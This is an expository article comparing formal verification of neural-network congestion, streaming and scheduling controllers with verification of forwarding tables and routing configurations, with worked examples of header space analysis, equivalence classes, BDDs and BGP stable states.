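# Formal verification of learned control policies compared with verification of explicit network configurations

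## What is being checked, a table of rules or a trained network?

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning, mostly carried out by software, to prove that a system has a stated property under every input it could receive, or to find an input that breaks the property. In computer networking, it can be applied to explicit configurations or to learned policies. An explicit configuration is the set of instructions in switches and routers that determine where each packet of data goes. A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters are set by training and which controls quantities such as a computer's sending rate or the quality of a video stream. Verification tools can prove some properties of an explicit configuration for every possible packet. Whether anyone can prove as much about a learned policy depends first on how it differs from a configuration.

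### Forwarding rules

A packet begins with a header, whose fields include the sender's address, the destination address and the type of traffic. A switch reads the header, looks in its table of forwarding rules for one that matches, and carries out that rule's instructions. OpenFlow is a standard through which software can program switches. In the Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch Specification Version 1.5.1* (2015), every rule has match fields, a priority, instructions and some bookkeeping data, such as packet counters and an expiry time. The instructions can send the packet out of a port (a connection to a neighbouring device), rewrite some of its header fields, or pass it to a later table in the same switch, but never to an earlier one.

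A rule may leave fields open, so one rule can cover billions of headers and two rules can cover the same header. The priority settles which of them applies. Suppose a switch holds only these two:

| Priority | Match | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | destination 10.0.1.x, remote-login traffic | drop |
| 10 | destination 10.0.x.x, any traffic | send out of port 2 |

A remote-login packet for 10.0.1.7 matches both rules, and the switch drops it because the drop rule has priority 20 and the other rule has priority 10. A web request to the same machine matches only the priority-10 rule and leaves by port 2. A packet for 192.168.0.1 matches neither rule. OpenFlow lets the operator add a catch-all rule of priority 0 for such packets, and without one the switch drops them. If someone swaps the priorities of the first two rules, the drop rule never applies, even though its match and action are unchanged.

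The rules currently installed in all the devices make up the data plane. The control plane produces these rules, and its main job is to adjust the forwarding tables to the network's topology and to outside requests, according to *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015). In most Internet routers, the control plane runs on the devices themselves, which exchange messages through routing protocols and follow configuration files that engineers write. Software-defined networking moves it into separate programs. Either way, when a link fails, the control plane computes new rules, and a proof about the old data plane no longer covers the network.

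*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) presents a method for checking forwarding tables without sending traffic. It lists several easily stated questions that operators have about a data plane: whether host A can reach host B, whether packets can loop forever or be lost, and whether one part of the network is fully isolated from another.

### Learned policies

A learned policy also maps a situation to an action, but nobody writes the mapping down. The usual way to obtain one is reinforcement learning. At each time step the agent, which is the decision-making program, receives an observation, takes an action and then receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total

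E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The later rewards matter a good deal in networking, because a sender that transmits too fast fills a queue now and loses packets afterwards.

In principle, a policy could be stored as a table with an entry for every combination of situation and action. Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a job scheduler's table would need up to 2¹⁰⁰ entries. A neural network with a manageable number of parameters replaces the table.

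Such a network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, work through a toy network with two inputs. For the input (1, 1), the two neurons of the first hidden layer have the values

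ReLU(1 + 2 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−5 + 1 + 2) = 0.

The next layer uses these values to compute ReLU(−2·4 + 1) = 0 and ReLU(3·4 − 3) = 9, and the output neuron multiplies the 9 by −2 to give −18. In a controller, that number would be the action, such as an instruction to slow down. Training starts from arbitrary weights, runs the agent, and adjusts the weights to make actions with better-than-average results more likely.

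Three controllers of this kind turn up again and again in work on verification.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2018) presents Aurora, a congestion controller that raises or lowers a sender's rate at the start of each short interval, based on recent delay and loss. Aurora's reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent.

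*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) describes Pensieve, which chooses the bitrate for the next chunk of video a player fetches. Each chunk is about four seconds long. Pensieve bases its choice on recent download speeds and the amount of video already in the player's buffer. Its reward is picture quality minus penalties for stalls and abrupt changes in quality.

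DeepRM schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Based on the cluster's free processor and memory capacity and the first few waiting jobs, it either starts one of those jobs or waits. Its reward favours a low average slowdown, where a job's slowdown is the time from its arrival to its completion divided by its running time.

Aurora observes three statistics for each of the last few intervals: the latency gradient (how fast delay is rising or falling), the latency ratio (mean delay divided by the lowest mean delay so far) and the sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets acknowledged). Jay and colleagues avoided absolute values such as milliseconds so that the policy would transfer between fast and slow links. If the network outputs a, the new sending rate is the old one times (1 + 0.025a) when a is positive or zero, and the old one divided by (1 − 0.025a) when a is negative. For example,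 an output of 2 raises the rate by 5 per cent.

Learning is attractive because it can improve performance. TCP CUBIC, the default congestion control in Linux, cuts its rate after any packet loss, even random loss unrelated to congestion, whereas Aurora's trained policy responds differently to random loss and congestion loss. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that Aurora used 93 per cent of a link with varying capacity, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC. But the same paper notes that the hand-written rules are provably stable and fair under idealized conditions, and Jay and colleagues themselves list fairness and safety among the remaining problems.

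All three networks are small. Eliyahu and colleagues count 48 neurons in Aurora, 384 in Pensieve and 20 in DeepRM, and suggest that the networks are small because engineers have already condensed the raw data into a few meaningful inputs. DeepRM, whose input is an image of the cluster's schedule, still has 89,451 parameters. Their results are for modified versions of these systems. Aurora's original network uses tanh, a smooth activation function that their verifier could not handle, so they retrained it with ReLU and obtained similar rewards. Pensieve and DeepRM originally output a probability for each action, while the modified versions output one definite action.

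Training happens mostly in simulation, which is fast but covers a narrow range of conditions. Pensieve's simulator gets through 100 hours of video downloads in 10 minutes. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes Aurora's training as involving a single sender and a single receiver on a single link, with bandwidths from 1.2 to 6 megabits per second. Jay and colleagues found that in emulated networks the policy kept links almost fully used at up to 128 megabits per second, far outside that range. It did badly on links with a delay of 1 millisecond, where ordinary packet processing added noise that the simulator lacked. The first result is reassuring, but I would not want to guess the second from it, and an operator can't learn from either how the policy would behave in untested conditions.

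### Testing and proof

Testing a system on chosen inputs can expose a fault, but it cannot establish that no fault exists. Firewalls commonly match on five header fields (two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol number), which take up 104 bits in IPv4 and allow about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 600 trillion years. A neural controller's inputs are, for practical purposes, real numbers, so there are infinitely many to test.

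Verification covers the whole set of inputs at once. Eliyahu and colleagues formulate the verification query for a neural network N as follows: is there an input x that satisfies a condition P and whose output N(x) satisfies a condition Q? Q normally describes a violation of the desired property. For the claim that the toy network's output is always positive, P places no restriction on the input, and Q is "the output is zero or less". The input (1, 1) gives an output of −18, which satisfies both conditions, so it is a counterexample to the claim. Verifiers report SAT, for "satisfiable", when such an input exists and UNSAT when none does, so UNSAT normally means that the desired property holds.

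A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound. Completeness takes a lot of computation, and the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes a family of faster methods that give it up by calculating with a set of outputs somewhat larger than the true one. If the larger set contains no bad outputs, the property holds. If it does contain some, they may all be outputs the network can't produce.

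The properties fall into two classes. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, for example that no remote-login packet reaches 10.0.1.x, or that Aurora never holds or raises its rate while losses are heavy. A finite run that ends in the bad event refutes it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that Aurora at some point speeds up when delay is minimal and no packets are lost. No finite run can refute this by itself, because the increase could still come at the next step. Eliyahu and colleagues instead look for a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, since the system could then repeat that loop forever.

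A general-purpose solver, such as a SAT solver, usually searches for counterexamples. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Headers are strings of bits, so they are easy to express in these variables. For the two-rule table above, remote-login traffic could leak through port 2 only if some header matches the lower rule, does not match the upper one, belongs to remote-login traffic and has a destination beginning with 10.0.1. Any header that meets the last two conditions matches the upper rule, which contradicts the second condition. The formula therefore cannot be true, and the solver has proved the property for every header without testing any individually.

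An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver also accepts statements of arithmetic, so it can be used on neurons. Landers and Doryab describe a neuron with t = 2x + 8y and output r as two conditional statements: if t > 0 then r = t, and if t ≤ 0 then r = 0. To prove that r is never negative for x and y between 0 and 1, the solver looks for values with r < 0. It finds none, because r is positive in the first case and zero in the second. A mixed-integer solver works on the same problem written as linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it can also find the largest or smallest value of a quantity. For each ReLU, a variable that is either 0 or 1 records which of the two cases applies. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and practical neural verifiers depend on ruling out most of them early.

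### Where the two objects differ

An engineer can read a single forwarding rule and see what it does. The combined effect is harder to work out, because thousands of rules across many devices overlap and rewrite packets that other rules handle, but the analysis can build on the meaning of each rule. A neural network's weights can also be inspected, and they determine its output exactly, but no single weight corresponds to a condition such as "if losses are heavy". This hinders people more than solvers, which require only equations, and both kinds of system can be expressed that way.

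Checking a trained neural network instead of a table of rules changes what there is to prove. Classical software verification aims to prove functional correctness, which means that a program agrees with the function it should implement. Landers and Doryab observe that people use neural networks precisely where they cannot write that function down. They can only list properties that the neural network should have, and they may have to devise definitions even for these. "No remote login to 10.0.1.x" is already precise, but "network conditions are excellent" needs a definition. Eliyahu and colleagues defined it as delay within 1 per cent of the lowest observed, no loss, and a nearly flat latency gradient, while conceding that such constants are somewhat arbitrary.

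The other difference is that a controller's actions change its later inputs, whereas a forwarding table stays the same as packets pass through it, at least until a rule expires or the control plane replaces it. If Pensieve picks a high bitrate, the download may drain the playback buffer and force low-quality chunks later on. If Aurora speeds up, delay and loss may rise by amounts that depend on the link and on other senders that Aurora cannot observe. The controller and its environment form a closed loop, so a proof about the loop needs an environment model, which is an assumed set of ways the network can respond.

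For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues require each new observation to repeat the previous history, shifted by one interval, with one new entry at the end. If a model allows more responses than the real network could produce, every proof remains valid, but a counterexample may be spurious because it relies on a response that never occurs. Leaving out a real response is worse, because the proof then doesn't cover that case. Verifying a sequence of decisions also takes more computing time. For t decisions in a row, the verifier works with t copies of the neural network, so the worst case for n neurons grows from 2ⁿ combinations to 2ᵗⁿ. With ten consecutive decisions, Aurora's 48 neurons become 480.

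## Which properties of a forwarding table can be checked for every packet?

Because packets don't change a forwarding table, the installed rules and a map of the links are enough to work out where every possible packet goes. A verifier can therefore check a packet's path and any changes to its header on the way. It can't check how fast packets travel, because a forwarding table doesn't record queues or competing traffic. Kazemian and colleagues left even bandwidth reservations out of their model.

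### Properties of a path

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models in network operations, gives compact definitions of four of the usual properties. Path(s, c) is the sequence of devices that a packet in traffic class c, such as web requests to one server, visits starting at the device s where it enters the network. The rules at each device determine the next one, and the sequence ends when a device delivers or drops the packet, or when the packet returns to a device it has already visited.

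| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| Reachability of t from s | Path(s, c) ends at t, without a drop or a loop |
| Isolation of t from s | t is not reachable from s |
| Passage through a required device w | t is reachable from s, and w lies on Path(s, c) |
| Absence of loops | Path(s, c) contains no device twice |

Isolation here is the negation of reachability, so a packet that loops forever counts as isolated from its destination. An operator who wants to confirm that a firewall drops the packet also has to check for loops.

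The definitions also assume that a packet follows a single path. Many switches spread traffic over several next hops, and the manufacturer may keep the algorithm that chooses among them secret. *Beyond a Centralized Verifier* (Xiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) calls each possible outcome a "universe" and requires the property to hold in all of them.

*Forwarding Tables Verification through Representative Header Sets* (2016) defines a black hole as a node that drops packets which the network could deliver elsewhere. Not every drop is a fault, because firewalls drop packets on purpose, so the operator has to tell the verifier which packets should arrive.

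Two firewalls can be checked for agreement without considering paths. Let P₁ and P₂ be the sets of headers that the first and second firewalls let through. The firewalls agree if P₁ − P₂ and P₂ − P₁ are both empty, and any header in either difference is a counterexample. Chou, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Fine-grained Distributed Data Plane Verification with Intent-based Slicing* that this check needs only a model of the two firewalls. They describe absence of loops as essentially the only property in practical use that needs a model of the whole network.

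### Sending a set of headers through the network

Header space analysis, which Kazemian and colleagues introduced in 2012, ignores what the fields of a header mean. It treats a header of L bits as a point in {0,1}ᴸ, the set of all strings of L zeros and ones. The model omits the packet's contents because devices are assumed to ignore them.

Each device becomes a transfer function T. If a packet with header h arrives at port p, then T(h, p) is the set of header-and-port pairs that come out. The set is empty if the device drops the packet and has several members if the device copies it to several ports. The header that leaves may differ from the one that arrived, which covers devices that translate addresses. A second function, Γ, carries a packet unchanged across a link. For a path through devices 1 to n, the packets that emerge are

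Tₙ(Γ(… Γ(T₁(h, p)) …)),

and the union over all paths from a to b contains everything that b can receive from a.

The method is practical because these functions work on whole sets of headers. A wildcard expression is a string of 0s, 1s and asterisks, where an asterisk stands for either bit, so `10**` covers four headers. A union of such expressions can describe any set of headers. To intersect two expressions, the verifier compares them position by position. It keeps equal bits and replaces an asterisk with the other expression's symbol. If one expression has a 0 where the other has a 1, the whole intersection is empty. For example, `10**` ∩ `**01` = `1001`. If the software stores 0 as 01, 1 as 10 and the asterisk as 11, it can compute the intersection with one bitwise AND, and the intersection is empty if any symbol in the result is 00.

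A rule applies only to headers that no higher-priority rule matches, so finding those headers means subtracting the higher-priority matches from the rule's own. The complement of `101*` is `0***` ∪ `*1**` ∪ `**0*`, where each expression flips one fixed bit and leaves the other bits as wildcards. Intersecting `10**` with this complement leaves only `100*`, so `10**` − `101*` = `100*`.

A small network with 4-bit headers shows the whole procedure. Router A links to routers B and C, which both link to a host.

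| Router | Headers | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A | `101*` | send to B |
| A | the rest of `10**` | send to C |
| B | `1***` | send to the host |
| C | `1001` | send back to A |
| C | the rest of `10**` | send to the host |

All three routers drop all other packets. To compute which packets can get from A to the host, the verifier starts at A with `****`, which represents all 16 headers.

1. A sends `101*` to B and `100*` to C. It drops `0***` and `11**`, which together make up twelve headers.
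2. At B, `101*` ∩ `1***` = `101*`, so both headers go on to the host.
3. At C, the set `100*` splits. The header `1000` goes to the host and `1001` goes back to A.
4. The header `1001` has returned to its starting point, and the verifier reports a loop.

The host can therefore receive three headers, the two matching `101*` and the single header `1000`. The verifier has covered all 16 headers without simulating any individual packet. Simulating every header would be easy with 16 of them, but it is infeasible with the 2¹⁰⁴ combinations of the usual five fields.

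A packet that returns may still leave the loop, because a device may have rewritten its header along the way. Kazemian and colleagues run the transfer functions backwards to find the set O of original headers that produced the returning set R. If R and O share no headers, the loop ends after one round. If R lies inside O, the loop is infinite. Otherwise, the verifier repeats the test with R ∩ O, which shrinks at each step. In the example, both sets are `1001`, so the loop is infinite. Real IP packets carry a counter that each router reduces by one. Routers drop a looping packet when its counter reaches zero, but it wastes capacity on every round until then.

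Running the functions backwards also helps whenever headers are rewritten, because it gives the operator the header that the source would have to send, which may be very different from the one that arrives.

Rewriting headers can also break isolation between two customers who share a network and each have a reserved set of headers. Even if these sets are disjoint at every port, traffic can leak if a rule rewrites one customer's header into the other's set. To test for this, the verifier applies each customer's rules to all the headers in that customer's set, at every port, and checks whether any resulting header is in the other customer's set.

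### The first results on real networks

Kazemian and colleagues tried the method on Stanford University's backbone, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access-control rules (rules that permit or block traffic). Their Python program ran on a laptop and first compressed the forwarding entries to about 4,200. This was possible because four routers held a separate entry for every Internet subnet they knew of, all pointing to the same port. Compressing the tables and building the transfer functions took 151 seconds. A reachability test between two subnets then took 13 seconds on average, and a search for loops from 30 ports took 560 seconds.

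The search found infinite loops for packets to ten IP addresses. The loops ran between two virtual networks. Each network ran a protocol that prevented loops within it, but neither protocol covered packets that crossed into the other network and back. The loops did not appear in ordinary operation because the switches had learned the addresses of the machines concerned, so tests on live traffic might well have missed them. They could have appeared when the switches' entries for those addresses expired.

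Kazemian and colleagues also planted a typing error in a rule that discards traffic for Stanford's unused addresses. They wrote /16 instead of /14, so the rule covered only a quarter of the intended range, and packets for the rest bounced between Stanford and its Internet provider. The program found the loop in less than ten minutes, and its output could be used to trace the loop to the faulty line in the configuration.

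Other early tools used general-purpose solvers. Anteater translates the data plane and the violation of a property into one logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, which returns a violating header if there is one. Header space analysis instead computes all violating headers. Network Optimized Datalog expresses the network and the operator's question in Datalog, a language of logical rules, and completed a check on 820,000 forwarding rules in 12 minutes.

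Batfish, a widely used open-source tool for checking configurations, originally used Datalog. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons from the Evolution of the Batfish Configuration Analysis Tool* that Datalog had significant limitations for generating and analysing forwarding state, and that binary decision diagrams, a type of data structure, proved far more versatile.

### Grouping headers into classes

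The 16 headers of the example show only five kinds of behaviour.

| Class | Number of headers | At A | At B | At C | Result when sent from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `101*` | 2 | to B | to host | to host | delivered |
| `1001` | 1 | to C | to host | to A | loops |
| `1000` | 1 | to C | to host | to host | delivered |
| `11**` | 4 | drop | to host | drop | dropped |
| `0***` | 8 | drop | drop | drop | dropped |

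These are the network's equivalence classes, sets of headers that every device treats alike. Papers on verification also call them atomic predicates, or atoms. Router A drops both `11**` and `0***`, but the two classes remain separate because B would deliver one of them, and that matters for traffic that enters the network at B. A property that holds for one header of a class holds for all of them, so five checks settle the matter for 16 headers. (A ReLU network also divides its inputs into sets, its linear regions, on each of which it computes one linear function.)

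*NDD* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to compute the classes. The verifier starts with one class that contains every header. For each output port in turn, it splits every existing class into the headers that leave through that port and those that don't, discarding empty parts. In the example, A's port to B separates `101*` from the rest, and A's port to C separates `100*`. B's port to the host then divides the remainder into `11**` and `0***`. C's port to A splits `100*` into `1001` and `1000`, and C's port to the host changes nothing. The verifier can then number the classes from 1 to 5, represent each port by a short list of these numbers, and trace traffic through the network by intersecting the lists.

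The splitting needs a good way to store sets, and lists of wildcard expressions are awkward because two different lists can describe the same set. For example, `101*` with `1000` covers the same three headers as `10*0` with `1011`. A binary decision diagram (BDD) avoids this problem. Each node in this graph tests one bit and has one exit for 0 and another for 1, and every path ends at "true" or "false".

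The diagram for the three headers that the host can receive from A has four nodes. A first bit of 0 or a second bit of 1 leads to "false". A third bit of 1 leads to "true". If the third bit is 0, a fourth bit of 0 leads to "true" and a fourth bit of 1 leads to "false". Once the software has merged duplicate nodes and removed redundant ones, each set has exactly one diagram for any fixed order of the bits, so the verifier can immediately check whether two sets are equal. A regular set has a small diagram even if it contains billions of headers.

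### The worst case, and why real tables avoid it

None of these checks is fast for every table. *Forwarding Tables Verification through Representative Header Sets* points out that most verification tasks are NP-hard once rules can match arbitrary combinations of fields. Its example is the simple task of checking whether some header matches no rule in the table. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

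A header does not match the rule `1*0*` if its first bit is 0 or its third bit is 1. To match no rule in the table, a header must satisfy an "or" condition like this for every rule. Finding values that satisfy a list of "or" conditions is the problem that SAT solvers work on, and it was the first problem proved to be NP-complete.

In header space analysis, a set of packet headers can fragment as it passes through routers. If a set consisting of R₁ wildcard expressions meets a table of R₂ rules, up to R₁ × R₂ expressions can come out, and the next router can multiply them again. Kazemian and colleagues assume that in real networks each expression overlaps only a few rules. The time for a reachability test then grows as dR², where R is the number of rules in the largest table and d is the number of hops on the longest path, whereas trying every L-bit header takes time proportional to 2ᴸ. They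 argue that most splitting happens at access-control rules, while forwarding rules become less specific towards the core of a network. This is an assumption about how engineers build networks, not a mathematical guarantee.

*Forwarding Tables Verification through Representative Header Sets* proposes the number of equivalence classes as the main measure of difficulty. Most forwarding rules match a prefix (the first few bits) of the destination address. Any two prefixes either nest or do not overlap, so n of them divide the headers into at most n + 1 classes. If n rules on different devices each test a different bit, they can produce 2ⁿ classes. Twenty prefix rules therefore produce at most 21 classes, while 20 single-bit rules can produce more than a million.

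Real networks lie between these extremes, though much nearer the first. Li and colleagues cite a count from Purdue University's campus network, where only 25 of 392 access-control lists match on more than one field. This pattern, which they call "field locality", keeps each rule simple, but the number of classes can still be large because rules about different fields combine. If the rules on source addresses distinguish 10 groups and the rules on destination addresses distinguish 12, the network can have 120 classes.

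Li and colleagues measured the effect on data centres that they synthesized to resemble production networks, in which packets carry several layers of headers. With six leaf switches (the switches to which servers connect), an established verifier called APKeep produced 28,077 classes and used 4.36 gigabytes of memory. They then gave APKeep a new kind of decision diagram, which computes the classes of each field separately instead of combining the fields. This reduced the total to 112 classes and the memory to 0.01 gigabytes. The 112 is a sum over fields, so the network can have more than 112 kinds of behaviour. With 500 leaf switches, the new version had 11,544 classes and needed about 7 gigabytes, while APKeep with ordinary BDDs failed to finish within 24 hours on a network with ten leaf switches.

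The gain depends heavily on the network. The two versions took about the same time on the Stanford data and on Internet2, a research backbone, because nearly all the rules there match only the destination address. Li and colleagues also altered the Purdue rules until all of them matched five fields at random values, which destroys field locality. The new version slowed in proportion to the number of altered rules, while ordinary BDDs became faster.

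### Checking one change at a time

A verifier that takes ten minutes is adequate for a network whose rules change once or twice a day. In a data centre that moves virtual machines around, rules may change thousands of times a second. But a new rule usually affects few headers, so the verifier can keep its earlier results for the rest.

VeriFlow stores the rules in a trie, a tree that branches on successive bits of the header. When a rule changes, VeriFlow looks up the overlapping rules, computes the equivalence classes within the affected range, and traces only those classes through the network.

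*Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, 2013) describes NetPlumber, which keeps a graph whose nodes are forwarding rules. An edge runs from one rule to another if a link connects their devices and some header leaving the first rule can match the second. NetPlumber sends sets of headers along these edges and stores the set that arrives at each rule. When a rule is added, NetPlumber connects it to its neighbours, removes the headers it matches from the sets handled by lower-priority rules in the same table, and sends those headers along the new edges. It then repeats the checks that the altered sets affect.

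Suppose an engineer deletes C's rule for `1001` in the 4-bit network. C's remaining rule then matches that header and sends it to the host, which ends the loop. The classes `1001` and `1000` merge into `100*`, leaving four classes. NetPlumber does not have to recheck `101*`, because nothing on its path has changed.

The time NetPlumber takes to add a rule grows as r + spd, where r is the number of entries in a table, s the number of points from which NetPlumber sends out test sets, p the number of edges at the new rule, and d the longest path in hops. On Google's network between its data centres, the Stanford backbone and Internet2, checking a typical change against one policy took between 50 and 500 microseconds on average. A link failure or recovery takes longer to process, a few seconds, because it adds or removes many edges at once.

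In a software-defined network, NetPlumber can sit between the control plane and the switches and block a rule that would violate a policy. A conventional network has no such central point, so NetPlumber detects changes through notifications or by polling the switches. An error may therefore already be active by the time the tool finds it.

When a network starts up or recovers from a major fault, many switches rewrite their forwarding tables at the same time. In *Flash Fast, Consistent Data Plane Verification for Large Scale Network Settings*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) call this an update storm and argue that earlier verifiers could not keep up. Their tool, Flash, processes the rules in batches, but Xiang and colleagues, who built a competing tool, found it slow at handling single changes.

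### Splitting the work

A central verifier has to collect the tables of every device and hold them in memory. Chou and colleagues report that this can take hundreds of gigabytes, which is a lot for a company that wants to run the verifier alongside its other management software. Their tool, Scylla, models only what each property requires. To check whether one machine can reach another, it follows the set of headers from the first machine and adds only the rules those headers encounter. Connected to a production network, Scylla checked 3,000 properties in less than three and a half minutes on five virtual machines with one thread each.

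Xiang and colleagues move the checking onto the switches, which have little computing power to spare. Their system, Tulkun, treats verification as a counting problem. A planner first works out all the paths that would satisfy the property. Each switch then counts how many copies of a packet would reach the destination from there along those paths, and passes the count back towards the source.

Suppose the property to check is that every header in `10**` gets from A to the host without a loop. The permitted paths go through B or C. B reports one copy for `101*`. C reports one copy for `1000` but none for `1001`, because it sends that header back to A. A combines these reports with its own rules and gets a count of zero for `1001`, which refutes the property without any device needing a view of the whole network.

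In a simulation based on a real, large data centre, Tulkun completed its check in 40 seconds. Flash took 297 seconds, and VeriFlow, APKeep and the older AP Verifier took tens of hours. Flash and AP Verifier were faster than Tulkun on two wide-area networks with comparatively few rules. On a physical testbed of nine switches, a full check took 0.99 seconds, and checking a single change took at most 5.4 milliseconds in 80 per cent of cases. Xiang and colleagues also ran the tasks on four commercial switch models, where initialization took at most 1.75 seconds and used at most 20 megabytes of memory per device.

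Tulkun's verdict eventually matches the installed tables, but while changes are still spreading, the network may pass through states that Tulkun never verifies. Similarly, a central verifier may be checking tables that are out of date. When Xiang and colleagues withheld the updates of three randomly chosen devices from Flash, it detected no errors in 80 per cent of the trials on 9 of 11 networks.

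Data-plane verification is in commercial use. Li and colleagues note that large service providers have deployed some verifiers to detect misconfigurations, and Chou and colleagues mention several commercial products and periodic checks of Microsoft's data centres. Verification that runs on the switches themselves was at an earlier stage of adoption in 2023. Xiang and colleagues reported that year that a couple of major manufacturers were evaluating Tulkun, and that the community behind SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, was reviewing a proposal to include it.

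Few network operators outside the largest companies appear to use verification tools. Krentsel and colleagues (2025) surveyed network engineers and interviewed ten more, who ran networks for universities, businesses and Internet providers. Most of them knew about the tools, but only a handful had made meaningful use of one in production. They mostly had Batfish in mind, which starts from the configuration files that produce the forwarding tables rather than from the tables themselves.

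## Can the routing configuration be checked before it produces any table?

Checking a configuration before it is installed lets an engineer find mistakes before they affect any packets. This is harder than checking a table, because a proof about the configuration has to cover every table it can produce. The table depends on which links are down, which routes neighbouring networks announce and, sometimes, the order in which messages arrive.

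### How one configuration yields several tables

Routers build their tables by passing routes to one another. A route is a message that offers a path to a destination, along with attributes such as the path's length. Zhang, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues (2026), in *CB-VER*, use a standard model of this process. Each router v may start with a route of its own, init(v). A transfer function f changes or drops a route as it crosses a link, according to the configuration files. An operation ⊕ picks the better of two routes. The network has settled when the route r(v) at every router v satisfies

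r(v) = init(v) ⊕ f(r(u₁)) ⊕ f(r(u₂)) ⊕ …,

with one term for each neighbour u₁, u₂ and so on. A set of routes that satisfies all these equations is a stable state, and it determines the forwarding tables. The equations can have more than one solution.

Such cases are easy to build with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which connects the Internet's networks and also runs inside many data centres. Engineers can give a route a number called its local preference, which routers compare before path length. A BGP router also rejects any route whose path already contains that router. Suppose routers 1 and 2 are linked to each other, and each has a direct link to destination D. Each router gives local preference 200 to routes from the other and 100 to its direct route.

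If router 1 acts first, it takes its direct link and announces the path 1–D. Router 2 prefers this to its own link and uses 2–1–D. It announces that path to router 1, which rejects it because the path already includes router 1. Neither router can now improve its route, so the network is stable. If router 2 acts first, the network instead settles with router 1 sending its traffic through router 2. Suppose that a firewall guards the link from router 2 to D and that all traffic must pass through it. Traffic passes through the firewall only in the second outcome. A simulation that processes the messages in one order shows only one outcome, so an engineer who saw the second would not know that a restart could produce the first.

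*Control Plane Compression* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case with three identically configured routers. One must forward in the opposite direction from the other two, and message timing determines which one.

Link failures multiply the cases further. A network of 100 links has one case with no failure, 100 with one failed link and 4,950 with two, for a total of 5,051. Allowing a third failure adds 161,700 cases and brings the total to 166,751. At one second per simulation, the smaller set takes 84 minutes and the larger one 46 hours. Outside announcements can't be listed this way, because a neighbouring network may announce almost any destination with almost any path.

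### Simulation, solvers and state search

Batfish reads the configuration files, simulates the routing protocols until they settle, and checks the resulting tables with methods like those used on installed tables. Each run covers only one set of working links and one set of outside announcements. Prabhu, Chou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Plankton* that Batfish also follows only one order of events, so it can miss a violation when a network has several stable states.

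Minesweeper does without the simulation. It writes the stability equations as a formula and asks an SMT solver for a stable state that violates the property. In the two-router network, let x₁ mean that router 1 sends through router 2, and x₂ that router 2 sends through router 1. Router 1 receives an acceptable offer from router 2 exactly when router 2 uses its direct link, and the same holds the other way round. The equations therefore reduce to

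x₁ = not x₂ and x₂ = not x₁.

Traffic bypasses the firewall when x₁ is false. The solver adds that condition and returns the bad outcome, in which x₁ is false and x₂ is true. Further variables can record whether each link is up and what each outside network announces, so a single query can cover every combination.

This generality makes Minesweeper slow on large networks. Beckett and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred devices, while many data centres have more than a thousand. When Prabhu and colleagues used it to look for loops in a network of 245 devices, it had not finished after four hours. When they allowed two link failures, it finished only on the smallest of their fat trees, which are layered data-centre networks with many parallel paths.

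Their own tool, Plankton, goes back to running the protocols but also explores the alternatives. It divides the packet headers into equivalence classes. For each class and each choice of failed links, it starts with only the destination having a path. It repeatedly picks a router that can improve its path until none can, then checks the property. Where the order might matter, the model checker SPIN tries every choice. In the two-router network, the search branches at the first step and finds both outcomes.

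Most orders of events lead to the same result, and Plankton is fast because it skips the redundant ones. Prabhu and colleagues prove that every stable state can be reached by a run in which no router changes a path it has chosen. Plankton can therefore abandon a run as soon as a router would have to change its path. It also looks for routers that already have the best offer they could receive, and lets one of them act without trying the alternatives. On a ring of 16 routers with one failure, the search took 2.4 milliseconds with all these shortcuts and 266 seconds with none.

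The table shows how long Plankton took, on eight processor cores, to check that every router can reach every other. The last two networks have the topologies of real Internet providers.

| Network | No failures | Up to one | Up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tree, 45 routers | 0.49 s | 0.55 s | 2.09 s |
| Fat tree, 125 routers | 1.90 s | 9.34 s | 159 s |
| Provider AS 1775, 87 routers | 1.02 s | 2.73 s | 155 s |
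| Provider AS 1221, 108 routers | 1.12 s | 2.80 s | 107 s |

Even with the shortcuts, checking a second failure takes a lot of computation on the larger networks. Prabhu and colleagues do not see this as a problem because they expect operators to ask about only a few failures.

They also checked ten real configurations from three organizations and found that the tables varied only with which links failed. Message order made no difference, so one simulation per failure case would have found every stable state. This small sample suggests that networks like the two-router example are uncommon in practice, and that failures and outside announcements are the main reasons to use verification instead of simulation alone.

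### Smaller networks and separate proofs

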